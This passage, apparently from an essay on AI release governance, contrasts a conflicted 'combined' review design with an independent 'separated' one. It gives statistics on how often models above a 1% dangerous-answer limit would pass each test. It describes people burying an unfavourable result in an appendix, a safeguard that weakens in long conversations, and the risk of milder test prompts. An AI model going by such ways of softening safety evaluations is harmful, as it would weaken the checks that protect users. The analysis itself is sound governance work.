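In the combined design, the safety lead is due to present the model on Thursday, owns shares and reports to the head of product. The company's rule is "below 1%", with no required level of certainty. The lead's draft mentions the 1.5%, but the head of product moves that sentence to an appendix because the summary is getting long. The chief executive reads that the model scored 0.6%, within the limit, and approves the launch. There was no override or lie, so there would be nothing to record in the log.

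In the separated design, the reviewers decided beforehand that they must be 95% confident of a rate below 1%. With 500 requests, this allows at most one dangerous answer. If there are more but the result is still unclear, they run 2,000 new requests, which allows at most 12. The table shows how often models with different true rates would pass each test:

| True rate of dangerous answers | Combined design: at most 4 in 500 | Separated design: at most 1 in 500 | Larger test: at most 12 in 2,000 |
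|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 98% | 56% | 99% |
| 0.6% | 82% | 20% | 58% |
| 1.2% | 28% | 2% | 0.5% |

If a model breaks the limit, the combined design would release it more than a quarter of the time. The stricter first test nearly always catches such a model, but it also holds up 44% of models that are well within the limit. The larger test corrects most of those mistakes but adds two weeks.

The reviewers therefore report an unclear result on Monday and ask for the larger test. The head of product cannot change their report, but argues in an attached reply that a competitor launches next week, a large customer may leave, and the older model now in use has worse safeguards. These are reasonable points. The chief executive asks the board committee to permit the launch. The committee refuses a full release but allows a trial with 20 vetted customers, and the log records the request and the answer.

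Meanwhile, a safety engineer in the product team traces two of the three answers to a safeguard that weakens in long conversations, and fixes the safeguard. The repaired model gives 6 dangerous answers to the 2,000 new requests. The reviewers can now be confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below about 0.6%, and they approve the release. The engineer presents the model two weeks late, and the reviewers publish both results.

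The delay has cost the company money, and the large customer may have left. If the original model's true rate was 0.3%, the company could have launched on the first Thursday without breaking its limit, although nobody could have known that on Monday. The head of product has also learned that a few bad answers can delay a launch by two weeks. Arguing for milder test requests will be the easiest way to avoid a delay next time, so the reviewers should choose the requests themselves.
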